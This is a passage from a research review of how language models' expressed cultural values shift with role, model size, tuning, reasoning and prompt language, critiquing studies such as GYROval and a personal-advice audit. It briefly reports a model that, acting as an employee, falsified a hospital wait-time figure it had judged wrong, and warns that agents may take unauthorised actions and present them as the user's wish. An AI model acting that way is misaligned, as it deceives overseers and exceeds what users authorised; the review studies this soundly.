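Relative to what was achievable, the role changed the models' ranking most on the secular axis, but it also changed the ranking on the emancipative axis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. Among the models in the middle, T-Lite moved between 19th and 4th on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b between 4th and 18th on the secular one. Didenko and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking remains stable, which is a fair description of the extremes but overstates the stability of the middle.

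Trhlik and colleagues obtained an average W of 0.66 in a side experiment but drew the opposite conclusion, that no ranking of the models was independent of context. Nine models wrote free text for five kinds of task, and classifiers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The conclusions differ partly because the studies applied different standards, since a ranking can be much more consistent than chance and still change with context. The models also differed by only about 0.3 percentage points on a typical trait, so a tiny shift in scores could change their ranking, whereas the models' overall scores in GYROval ranged from 0.551 to 0.839.

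A company can use a ranking to choose between models, but a user normally deals with one model inside one product, and it makes no difference to her that competing models would have shifted too. If Sonar Pro acts for her, the relevant number is 0.353, regardless of how the model ranks.

### Is it the role or the scenario?

Themes and facets are balanced across roles, but every combination has its own scenario, so the model never gives advice about the situation it later judges. The scenario matters a great deal. In a side study by Didenko and colleagues, four smaller models all gave the same answer to just over half of the scenarios.

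Each role has 56 scenarios over both axes, so the gap of 0.096 between adviser and agent amounts to about five scenarios. Scenario content affects the answers so much that, by a rough calculation, assigning scenarios to roles at random would often produce a gap of 0.07. The lower score for agents is therefore weak evidence of a role effect. Sixteen of the twenty models show it, but they all answered the same scenarios, so their agreement is weaker evidence than sixteen independent results would be. The gap of 0.224 between agent and judge is too big to attribute to random assignment, but it could still come from a systematic difference in how the scenarios were written, for example if the people being judged had mostly done harmless things.

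The order of the options is another problem. In 141 of the items, Didenko and colleagues could tell from the wording which option was secular or emancipative, and it came second in 129 of those. They never reversed the order in the main test. The average share of second-option answers matches the published value score to within 0.006 in every role, so the results could almost equally be described as a preference for the second option. If that preference were the same in every role, it would raise all four scores without changing the gaps between them. But it may vary, because position probably matters most when a model is otherwise undecided, and that may happen more often in some roles than in others. The second options were also longer and contained nearly twice as many hedging words, so a model that became more cautious in its wording when judging people would look more emancipative. Didenko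 and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but the pilot's records don't include the models, the number of items or the size of the effect.

The test also used a single prompt template, so we don't know how much the scores would change if the prompt were reworded. No people took the test. They may well be more permissive about what a stranger has done than about what they would do on a client's behalf, in which case the models would be showing the same pattern as people.

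Two other studies keep the situation fixed so that the effect of the model's role is not confused with the effect of the content. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, wrote each of 248 scenarios twice, once with the model as the person acting and once as an observer of that person. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, requires a figure below 30 minutes. As an observer, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered that Dana should enter the true figure. As Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

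In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, OLMo took an action that it had judged wrong as an observer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar gap, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Tulu 3 and GPT-OSS-20B had none that the test could detect. The comparison is imperfect because the observer reasoned before answering, while the actor had to reply with one letter. The models are also small, and the scenarios concern honesty and rules more than culture. Still, the results show that some models can respond differently to the same facts when they are the ones acting.

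*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found a much smaller gap. It tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, colleague, friend or relative. The prompts asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" The models predicted that people would often protect those close to them, but their own decisions stayed close to what they called right, which was nearly always to report. A user from a society where loyalty to family comes first may not welcome that consistency.

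However, GYROval's agent only picks one of two sentences, such as "yes, I report it", and doesn't actually send a report. Its scores may therefore be a poor guide to what a model does with access to someone's email. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between moral judgement and behaviour widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents, citing stress tests with conflicting goals or social pressure.

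### Giving the model an occupation

A developer can also assign a role by naming a profession. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) put the ten map questions to five open-weight models: Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS. Before each question, the prompt told the model that it was an average human being working as, say, an accountant. The 234 occupations came from a list that Eren and colleagues drew up with ChatGPT. Every occupation got the same questions, so differences in content can't explain why the answers shifted.

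Most occupational fields stayed in the self-expression half of the map, around Protestant Europe. Design, counselling and social services were far towards the self-expression end. Accounting, insurance and cybersecurity moved up towards secular values and were closer to the Confucian countries. Police officers, military officers and judges moved towards the centre, and pastors moved down towards traditional values, near Latin America.

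The regional labels need care because Eren and colleagues assigned every occupation to the region with the nearest centre, however far away it was. They also did not compare the results with the answers of real auditors or pastors. An auditor "near" the Confucian countries may therefore not answer like people there. Because the prompt has the model imitate a worker, the model may reproduce a stereotype that would not appear if it were simply auditing accounts.

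Even so, the result is relevant to the woman with the job offer. A care agency could describe its assessor as a social worker or as a risk analyst without thinking of this as a cultural choice. In these models, the social worker description is associated with more self-expression than the risk analyst description.

### Recognising a value and playing someone who holds it

If giving a model a role also changes the values it expresses, a developer might name the value in the prompt instead. *Knowing But Not Doing* tested two ways of doing this on versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, using its 15,000 advice questions. In one, the model had to pick the action that best reflected a given value, such as achievement or tradition. In the other, it had to answer as a person who strongly holds that value.

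When the models only had to identify the intended action, they were right 88.7% of the time, close to the 91.3% that human experts scored on a sample of 50 questions. They were less accurate when they had to role-play the person. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy dropped most, by 3.9 percentage points on average and by 6.6 for the value of achievement. *Knowing But Not Doing* calls this drop "role-play resistance".

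That name is too strong for a difference of a few points. Someone who values achievement doesn't pursue it in every quarrel with a spouse, so a good impersonation might sometimes depart from the textbook answer. The study also reports drops of up to 10% on the questions that a model had answered correctly in the identification task. But because those questions were selected for correct answers, accuracy on them starts at 100%, and any inconsistency between the two tasks, even a random one, counts as a drop. The experiment does show that models are slightly less reliable at giving a traditional answer in character than at recognising one.

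### One model as adviser and agent

Suppose the woman's counselling app runs on gpt-oss-120b. When she asks whether to take the job abroad, it advises her to accept and arrange paid care for her father. The developer then releases an agent version of the app, which uses the same model but can read and reply to her messages. She connects it to her email and writes, "Please sort things out with the company and with Dad's care before Friday."

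The agent could accept the offer and book a care visit, or it could ask the employer for a later start because her father has written that he expects her to stay. Her instruction doesn't determine which it should do. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to tell whether a user's stated preferences determine an action. It warns that agents may therefore do things the user never authorised and present them as what the user wanted.

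GYROval gives an idea of how often the adviser and the agent might decide differently. As an adviser, gpt-oss-120b chose the second option, usually the secular or emancipative one, 67% of the time, and as an agent 42%. If those rates held for the same 100 decisions, at least 25 would come out differently, but they may not hold because the adviser and the agent faced different scenarios. For Mistral Medium 3.1 the rates are 74% and 79%, so the agent would, if anything, be slightly more likely than the adviser to put her independence first.

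The model might reasonably be somewhat more cautious when it acts than when it advises. It can give bold advice because she will think it over, but an email to an employer is hard to take back, and asking for more time keeps both options open. However, she could lose the job because of the delay, and the agent's caution would then have the same effect as a judgement that her duty to her father comes first.

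People seem to consider an AI system's decisions when they choose one for new work. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read responses from several AI advisers and then picked advisers for tasks in which the AI would give advice, write a draft or act. Their choices shifted towards advisers that had recommended decisions in line with the participants' own values. Their choices did not shift reliably between two advisers that made the same value-aligned decisions for different reasons. Participants could also decline AI help in the new tasks, which may account for some of the change.

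The woman would be choosing her agent in much the same way, based on advice she had liked from the model in another role. Unless the agent shows her the email before sending it, she won't know which values the email reflects until the employer replies.

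## Model size, training and reasoning mode

A developer can change the values a model expresses without changing the prompt. The company behind the counselling app might move to a smaller model to save money, replace last year's model with this year's, or switch off the reasoning mode to speed up replies, and the woman with the job offer wouldn't notice.

### Larger and smaller models of one family

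In 2024 size looked important. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to six chat models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen with 14 and 72 billion, and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model answered as 54 imaginary people of nine nationalities, and answered every question ten times per person. Zhong and colleagues then measured how far apart two models were, using the differences between real countries as the yardstick:

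separation = average over the nine countries of (b − a) / 2h

Here a is the average distance between a country's Hofstede scores and the other countries' scores when one model simulates them all, b is the distance from that country's scores to those of the countries as the second model simulates them, and h is the distance between the real countries' scores. A result above 1 means that the two models differ more than real countries do.

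By this measure, models of different sizes from one family often differed more than models from different families. Zhong and colleagues attributed the differences between sizes to ability, since larger models understand questions better. They argued that training data could not be the reason, because Meta had trained every size of Llama 2 on the same data. Models with very different cultural scores tended to have very different scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but models with similar MMLU scores did not always express similar values.

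This is weak evidence that size affects values. The six models form fifteen pairs, only four of which are within the same family. A model that misinterprets a questionnaire will also appear to have different values from one that interprets it correctly. Zhong and colleagues scored every unreadable answer as 3, the middle option, so a model that often fails to answer looks moderate. In Chinese, about 24% of Llama 2 13B's answers were unreadable until the researchers let it reply in English. Larger models' answers were not always more stable either. Shuffling the options changed Llama 2 70B's answers more than Llama 2 7B's (0.574 against 0.430), while in the Qwen family the smaller model's answers changed more (1.033 against 0.483).

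Newer model families show no such pattern. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. The models commented in their own words on government measures that restrict people's rights, and GPT-4.1 rated each comment from strong rejection to strong endorsement. Samway and colleagues found no systematic relation between size and the ratings, and suggest that training data or later tuning matters more. Ten models are too few to rule out a modest trend, but an effect larger than the difference between families should have been visible.

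Size may matter more when models are asked to imitate people from a named country. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as average people from 20 countries. Larger models came somewhat closer to the real scores. But the best model, GLM-4, was the second smallest, with 9 billion parameters. The trend also depends partly on guesses about size, such as 1,750 billion parameters for GPT-4. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared increasingly capable models from Google's Gemma family and from OpenAI. In Dutch, the more capable Gemma models were, the less they leaned towards American values. Across all the models and languages, however, more capable models were not consistently more or less American in their values.

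The effect of size is hard to isolate because models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. Mistral's Nemo, Small and Large are separate products, so a difference between them could come from anything Mistral did differently. Parameter counts can also be misleading. The largest Qwen 3 model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, fewer than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. A clean test would train several sizes on the same text, tune them in the same way, measure their values before and after tuning, and check that even the smallest understood the questions. Zhong and colleagues came closest to this with Llama 2, but they tested only the finished chat models.

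### 106 models among 95,000 people

The largest study of training and values provides much more evidence about model generations than about model size, whose effect it does not settle. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They gave each model 242 of the survey's questions in 625 versions each, for a total of about 150,000 answers per model. Each version set the question in an imaginary situation that combined some level of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and hierarchy.

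To compare people with models, the researchers converted both sets of answers into scores for the ten Schwartz values. A majority vote among five language models determined which values each survey question measured. A person's score for a value is their average answer to the questions that measure it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The human respondents fell into five groups. The largest, with 37.1% of them, scored high on stimulation and self-direction. The smallest, with 10.5%, scored very high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and most of the leading models resembled this group more than any other. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Nearly 92% of the squared gap came from a difference in average values, and little came from how widely the answers varied.

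The table gives two of the published figures for some of the models. The first is the model's distance from the average of all respondents, which for people is typically 0.527. The second measures how much the model's answers varied across the situations.

| Model | Distance from human average | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.079 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.116 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 0.150 |
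| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | 0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.696 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.909 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.766 | 0.069 |

In Zhang and colleagues' maps, the answers of early models such as GPT-2 are scattered loosely, while those of later generations cluster tightly, often outside the region where people are. They call this pattern "value crystallization" and attribute it to training that rewards the most positively framed human values.

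The table supports only part of this. GPT-5's answers were more scattered than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models in the study, had the most scattered answers in the table. The tightening is clearest when the comparison starts with GPT-2, but that model could barely follow a questionnaire, so its answers may be scattered mostly because it misunderstood the questions. The spread was also measured on a two-dimensional map, made with a technique that preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves distances.

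The phrase "outside the human range" also needs care, because the comparison is with national populations, and individuals differ much more than countries do. Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to the human average than the centre of the smallest group was, and that group contains one respondent in ten. Zhang and colleagues also found that about half of a representative set of models varied less than any nation. However, each set of answers came from a single model, and a single person would also vary less than a nation.

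The scoring is a bigger problem. All five language models assigned a question about how important friends are in life to stimulation and conformity. The labels the models agreed on did not include benevolence, the value in Schwartz's theory for caring about people close to you. Anyone who says that friends are very important therefore scores higher on stimulation, the value that most often came first for the leading models.

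The published scoring also lacks GESIS's correction for respondents who rate everything high or everything low. One of the five human groups, with 24.4% of respondents, scored low on all ten values, which looks more like a habit of giving low ratings than a set of priorities. Models that favour the high end of a response scale would score far from the human average for the same reason. The study is good evidence that models answer the World Values Survey differently from any national population, but weaker evidence about which values set them apart.

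### Does crystallization grow with size?

Zhang and colleagues say that larger models crystallize more. They describe a regression, a method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant, that would separate size from family and tuning:

value score = β₀ + β₁ log(parameters) + β₂ (tuned or not) + β₃ (family) + error

The coefficient β₁ would answer the question directly, but the researchers published none of the coefficients. They also had to estimate the number of parameters in closed models.

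In the published results, larger models did not consistently give less scattered answers. Answers became less scattered with size in the Qwen2.5 family, as the table shows, and in Qwen 3. But Hunyuan 7B's answers were more scattered than Hunyuan 4B's, and GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's were more scattered than those of their "mini" versions. Distance from people did not consistently rise or fall with size either. Among the Qwen2.5 models before tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model was the furthest from the human centre of the flattened map, at 6.4 units. The 3-billion model was the closest, at 1.8, and the two smaller models were further away. In the Qwen1.5 family, the 14-billion model was closer than the 7-billion one (3.1 against 7.1).

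Zhang and colleagues propose that a model must compress its training text into general rules because it can store only about 3.64 bits of information per parameter, and that values emerge from this compression. But a larger model can store more detail, so it should need to compress the same text less. The explanation therefore works only if the amount of training text grows faster than the model.

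### What instruction tuning does

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict text, which produces a base model. In *post-training*, the developer turns the base model into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good replies. Developers often then train the model on judgements of its replies made by people or other models. "Instruction tuning" is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

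Zhang and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions and found that tuning always shifted the average values and usually made the answers less scattered. The direction of the shift depended on the model family. They report that early Llama models moved away from the human reference direction, newer Llama models deviated less, and Qwen models moved almost straight towards it.

The detailed figures are more mixed. On the flattened map, tuning moved nine of the 18 Qwen models closer to the human centre and nine further away. In the Qwen 3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model's distance from the centre fell from 6.4 units to 0.9, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model's rose from 2.4 to 10.6. Llama 3.1 8B's distance rose from 1.7 to 7.7. Tuning therefore has large effects, but knowing a model's family is not enough to predict them.

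Evidence beyond this map also suggests that post-training matters. In 2026, researchers asked eight models open questions about culture in 24 languages and looked at which countries the models mentioned. The answers leaned towards Japan and the United States. Checking models at different stages of training, the researchers found the first clear signs of this leaning after supervised fine-tuning, not during pre-training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tested how favourably 14 models treated China and France. It traced the models' geopolitical preferences to post-training, although the language of the prompt could strengthen or weaken them.

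The lean towards Japan contrasts with many findings of an American default. In *Location Not Found* (2026), 32 models answered questions whose answers differ from place to place. American answers made up 50% of the models' output, compared with 26% of the answers in the dataset. This excess of American answers ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

Both results can be true. If a question has a different correct answer in each country, a model must assume where the user is, often the United States. An open question about culture calls for an interesting example, and Japan is a popular choice. Neither result shows that a model expresses Japanese or American values when it gives advice. A model that often mentions Japanese customs may still tell the woman with the job offer to put her own career first.

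Pre-training may also contribute to a leaning that first appears after fine-tuning. A base model continues whatever text it receives instead of answering questions, so it may have learned a great deal about Japan that does not show in its output. Fine-tuning could then reveal a leaning that was already there. To test whether fine-tuning creates the leaning or reveals it, researchers could tune the same base model on several sets of examples and see whether the leaning changes with the examples.

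### Which values respond to a prompt

A prompt can still move a model's values after training has set them. Zhang and colleagues describe the combined effect in what they call the prior-environment-cognition model. The *prior* consists of the values a model expresses with no system prompt and no written reasoning. The *environment* is the situation described in the prompt, and *cognition* is the reasoning the model writes before it answers. In its simplest form, the model adds them up:

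expressed values = prior + shift from the prompt + shift from reasoning + remainder

The remainder includes anything that happens because a prompt and reasoning act together. The shift from the prompt grows with pressure p, which runs from 0 to 1:

size of shift ≈ |χ|p − γp²

Here χ is how strongly a value responds to light pressure, and γ is how much the response weakens as the pressure grows. If χ is 0.4 and γ is 0.2, half the maximum pressure shifts the value by 0.15 and the maximum shifts it by 0.2, so doubling the pressure increases the shift by only a third.

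Situations that emphasised social norms significantly changed eight of the ten values, and those that emphasised hierarchy changed six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most easily, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. This suggests that a prompt can greatly change how ambitious a model's answers are without making them noticeably less kind.

Zhang and colleagues then used the model to predict the least intensive way to change each value. They tried a prompt, written reasoning and two kinds of training on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, and counted a method as effective if it shifted the value by about as much as national populations differ on it. A prompt was enough for most values. Power and tradition seemed to need training, and the training they tried did not shift tradition far enough in Qwen2.5.

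On a second dataset, 14 of the 20 predictions were correct. Assuming that a prompt would always be enough would have been correct in 17 of the 20 cases. The second dataset also contradicted the earlier result for power, because a prompt could change the power score in both models. This fits the finding that power responds easily to the situation. Zhang and colleagues themselves report a prompt that raised Qwen2.5's power score from 0.44 to 0.85.

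Tradition was the only value that prompting failed to move far enough in both models on both datasets. Training moved it far enough in Llama 3.2 but not in Qwen2.5. Both models are small, and larger ones may respond better. Tradition is the value the father appeals to when he expects his daughter to stay, so a developer who tells a small model to respect family custom should check that its advice actually changes.

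### Turning on the reasoning mode

Reasoning might change a model's values more than a line in the prompt does, because the model can weigh both sides before answering. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by adding the instruction "Let's think step by step". On average, hedonism rose by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, the two largest increases, while power fell by 0.014. On four-option questions, a shift of 0.056 is equivalent to moving one step on about one question in six.

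Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning pushes models towards conservation (tradition, conformity and security) and self-enhancement (power and achievement). Such small shifts are weak support for this conclusion, especially since the models' emphasis on power decreased.

Reasoning also made the models less responsive to the situation in the prompt. Their overall responsiveness, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squares of the 40 values of χ (one for each pairing of a value with a type of situation), fell from 1.58 to 1.39. This is a drop of 12%, although the paper gives it as 8%. Responses to economic pressure, social norms and hierarchy fell by 10% to 14%, but responses to risk rose by 13%. Risk must have had a fairly weak effect to begin with, because the overall drop is so close to the drop for the other three. Care assessments involve a lot of risk, so even a modest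 increase might matter there, but nobody has tested one.

Individual models changed more than the averages suggest. Zhang and colleagues list 24 tuned Qwen and Llama models with and without reasoning, and 19 of them moved closer to the human centre of the flattened map when they reasoned. All 16 models that started more than 2.6 units away moved closer, while five of the eight that started nearer moved away. This pattern could arise simply because an extreme first measurement tends to be followed by a less extreme one under different conditions, so the results don't establish that reasoning makes models more human.

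In GYROval, Didenko and colleagues turned on reasoning in five models, and 90% to 97% of the choices between the two options stayed the same. If at most 10% of choices change, a model's overall score can move by no more than 0.10, and by less if some of the changes cancel out. That is less than half the average gap between judging and acting. Reasoning mode therefore mattered less in this test than the assigned role appeared to, though different scenarios may have caused the gap between roles.

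A choice between two options can also hide a change in how strongly a model prefers one of them. Suppose a model gives independence a probability of 70% without reasoning and 60% with it. At a randomness setting of zero, it picks independence both times, so the choice counts as unchanged. A smaller drop, from 52% to 48%, would count as a switch. GYROval shows that reasoning seldom reverses a choice, but it may change the model's confidence more often.

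### Reasoning and stated values

Reasoning could also bring a model's advice closer to its stated values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested this on 4,941 requests for advice. For each request, the model first labelled each of the ten Schwartz values as one that advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on. It then wrote one reply directly and another after four steps of reasoning. Two other models identified the values in each reply.

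The main score, macro-F1, measures how well the values in the reply match the stated ones, giving equal weight to encouragement, neutrality and discouragement. A perfect match scores 1 and random labels score about 0.3. GPT-4o scored 0.4511 when it replied directly and 0.4219 after reasoning. Rakshit and colleagues repeated the test with four models on 500 of the requests:

| Model | Direct reply | After reasoning |
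|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4528 | 0.4150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4770 | 0.4324 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.4420 | 0.3988 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4772 | 0.4978 |

Three models followed their stated values slightly less after reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash followed them slightly more. All four differences are statistically significant. A second measure counts the steps between the stated and expressed labels, where going from "encourage" to "neutral" is one step, and adds them up over all ten values. On the full set of requests, GPT-4o's replies were about 3.4 steps from its stated values without reasoning and 3.6 with it.

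Rakshit and colleagues also found that stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice, while security and universalism were more likely to appear in both. They suggest that post-training favours socially acceptable advice. In a separate experiment, they had other models correct either the reasoning or the finished reply. Correcting the reply brought the advice closer to the target values more reliably.

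The researchers call reasoning that invokes values without acting on them "pseudo-deliberation", but their results don't quite justify the name. Good deliberation often involves raising a consideration and then deciding that it matters less than another. If GPT-4o's reasoning mentions the woman's wish for adventure but its reply leaves it out because her father's illness is more urgent, the researchers count that as suppression. They also collected the stated values only once and compared both replies with the same list. If reasoning changes the values a model would state, the reply after reasoning will match the old list less well even when it follows the new values perfectly. Collecting the stated values again after reasoning would show whether this happened.

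### Reasoning about a particular culture

Reasoning may be more useful when the model has something specific to reason about. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) gave models written descriptions of a country's norms before the models answered World Values Survey questions as people from that country. A model wrote the descriptions from five survey questions per topic and the most common answer to each. One described belief in God and an afterlife as central to American life. The researchers tested the models on the remaining questions for 18 countries, with a score of 100 meaning perfect agreement with the majority answers.

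The three models were small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Adding the norms raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 0.44 points, from 61.22 to 61.66, the 8-billion model's by 1.67 points and the 14-billion model's by 2.69. Example questions and answers without any description of norms helped the 14-billion model but made the other two worse. Adding the less popular survey answers to the material removed most of the benefit, perhaps because it made the norms less clear.

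Wang, Zhu and Sang attribute the larger gains to stronger reasoning, but the models also differ in other ways. The 7-billion-parameter model was built from a mathematics model, the 8-billion one from a general Llama model and the 14-billion one from a general Qwen model. The first two are almost the same size, yet one gained nearly four times as much as the other. Norms also helped models without a reasoning mode, but by less. The evidence lacks a comparison of the same model, given the same norms, with its reasoning turned on and off.

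Reasoning may not work equally well in every language. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how much a model's performance depends on where something appears in the prompt. With step-by-step prompting, one of the Qwen 3 models performed almost equally well at every position in English, but not in Arabic, Japanese or Spanish. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 also performed less evenly across positions in languages other than English. The study did not concern values, but someone who writes in Japanese with reasoning turned on may get an answer that depends more on the prompt's layout than someone who writes in English would.

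### Why the results disagree

The reasoning studies made different changes. Zhang and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, and Rakshit and colleagues prescribed four steps. Other models have a trained reasoning mode. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek-V3.2 had less position bias with trained reasoning than in its standard version. If this also applies to the order of answer options, reasoning could change a survey answer just by removing an order effect, and the change would not be evidence about the model's values. DeepSeek-V4 was nearly free of position bias even without reasoning, so this source of change may disappear in newer models.

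The studies also use different measures. An average over thousands of answers, like Zhang and colleagues' +0.056, stays small if reasoning raises some answers and lowers others. GYROval counts individual changes, but only when a choice flips. Rakshit and colleagues instead measure how well a model's advice matches its stated values, and that match can stay the same even when the advice changes a great deal.

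The task may explain much of the remaining difference. Most people would answer a survey question about the importance of family without much thought, and there is little for reasoning to weigh, whereas a request for advice contains details that can point either way. In the hiring experiment by Khan and colleagues, asking for reasons changed some ratings of cover letters much more than Zhang and colleagues' averages would suggest, even though the reasons may have come after the rating. The care agency's software also compares details and gives a rating from 1 to 5, so its developers should not be too reassured that 90% to 97% of two-option choices stayed the same. They would need to run the same cases with and without reasoning and count how many families' ratings change.

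## Prompt language, stated country and personal advice

Developers decide a model's role and whether it reasons first, but users supply two other cues, the language they write in and anything they reveal about where they are from. The woman with the job offer might describe her problem in Hindi, or write in English and add "I am from India". Either cue could change what the model tells her about her duty to her father. Zhong and colleagues found in 2024 that the same model can express different values in Chinese and in English. But most people who write in Hindi also live in India, so an experiment is needed to tell which cue a model responds to.

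### Ten dilemmas for users in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) separated the two cues in an audit of personal advice. The audit put ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?", to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, which closely resembles the case of the woman with the job offer, an eldest child could take a job abroad, but the parents are struggling at home. In others, a husband expects his wife to give up her career, a family has arranged a match with someone the user feels nothing for, and a manager has made a bad decision.

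Jeripity Venkata used four versions of each prompt: English with no country, the local language with no country, the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and English with that sentence. The English version with no country is the same for everyone, so Jeripity Venkata ran it once, as the American case, and got 30 answers (ten dilemmas for each of three models). Running the other three versions for nine other countries added 810 answers, for a total of 840.

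Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the answer's score was the average of their ratings. Jeripity Venkata paired each dilemma with one World Values Survey question and converted each country's average response to the same 1-to-5 scale to get the country's *anchor* for that dilemma. The gap is the score minus the anchor, so it is positive when the advice is more individualist than the anchor.

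The average gap was +0.76, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The table shows the scores for the nine countries, averaged over models and dilemmas. For comparison, the English prompts that named no country scored 4.23.

| Country | Local language | Local language, country stated | English, country stated | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | +1.85 |
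| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | +0.68 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but the published scores and anchors give larger gaps for Russia, China and Brazil than for India. Japan is the only country where the advice was less individualist than the anchor, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of Japan in the training data.

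The gap also varied by topic. It was +1.85 for the wife's career, about +1.8 for the arranged match and +1.44 for an unhappy marriage, but −0.26 for challenging a manager. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models are individualist about private life and deferential at work.

### What the gap measures

The audit illustrates the calculation with an Indian wife who wants to keep her job. If the judges' average score for the advice is 3.9 and India's anchor is 2.08, then

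gap = score − anchor = 3.9 − 2.08 = +1.82

The figure of 2.08 is the average of India's anchors for the five survey questions. The audit lists 1.00 as the anchor for this dilemma, which would make the gap +2.90. The published country averages fit the listed anchors, so the error affects only the example.

A more serious problem is that the score and the anchor measure different things. The 3.9 rates a piece of advice, while the anchor summarises people's answers to a general question about something else. A person may tell an interviewer that religion is very important and still urge a depressed friend to see a therapist. A 3 from the judges, meaning "balanced", may not correspond to a 3 on the converted survey scale. Even the American answers have a gap of about +0.65. Perhaps the models are more individualist than Americans, or perhaps the two scales don't match. The statistical tests can't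 distinguish these explanations, because they show only that the average gap differs from zero, and a gap of zero may not mean that the advice matches people's values.

One survey question also has to represent each dilemma, and most of the questions seem to be the wrong ones. Jeripity Venkata identifies them by number. In the World Values Survey questionnaire, four of the five numbers belong to questions on other subjects:

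| Dilemmas | Subject according to the audit | Question with that number |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' choice of degree, manager, doctor | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Wife's career | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged match, unhappy marriage | Divorce | Whether more respect for authority would be good |
| Eldest child abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
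| Therapy, religious event | Religion | Importance of religion |

Unless the numbers are misprints, the largest gap in the audit is between advice about a wife's career and trust in universities. For the eldest child, the audit compares the advice with opinions about male executives, although the survey's question about adult children's duty to care for their parents would have been a closer match.

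The conversion to a range of 1 to 5 is also doubtful. According to the audit, 1 and 5 correspond to the two ends of the survey's response scale. World Values Survey counts for the United States give an average of about 2.92 for confidence in the government, on a scale from 1 to 4. The stated formula turns this into

1 + 4 × (2.92 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 3.56

but the audit lists 4.10. It also gives Japan an anchor of 5.00 for both religion and respect for authority, which would require every Japanese respondent to have chosen the most extreme answer. The anchors look as if the lowest country in some group became 1 and the highest became 5.

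If so, a 5.00 means only that Japan ranked first. Because no advice can score above 5, Japan's gap can never be positive on the four dilemmas that use those two questions. Nigeria's anchors on the same four dilemmas are 1.00 or 1.09, so its gap there can hardly be negative. Part of the contrast between the two countries therefore follows automatically from the scoring. Jeripity Venkata found that Japan's gap stayed negative, at −0.48, without the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, but that check still includes two of the four dilemmas with extreme anchors.

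The judges are another source of uncertainty. Their ratings correlate at 0.575, so they share only about a third of their variation. Random disagreement mostly cancels out over 840 answers, but a bias common to both judges doesn't, and no people rated the advice. The judges also saw each user's country, which could have influenced their ratings. Nigeria allows a check on this because its local-language prompts are in English and identical to the American ones. The answers scored 4.17 with the user labelled Nigerian and 4.23 with the user labelled American, so the country label made little difference in this comparison.

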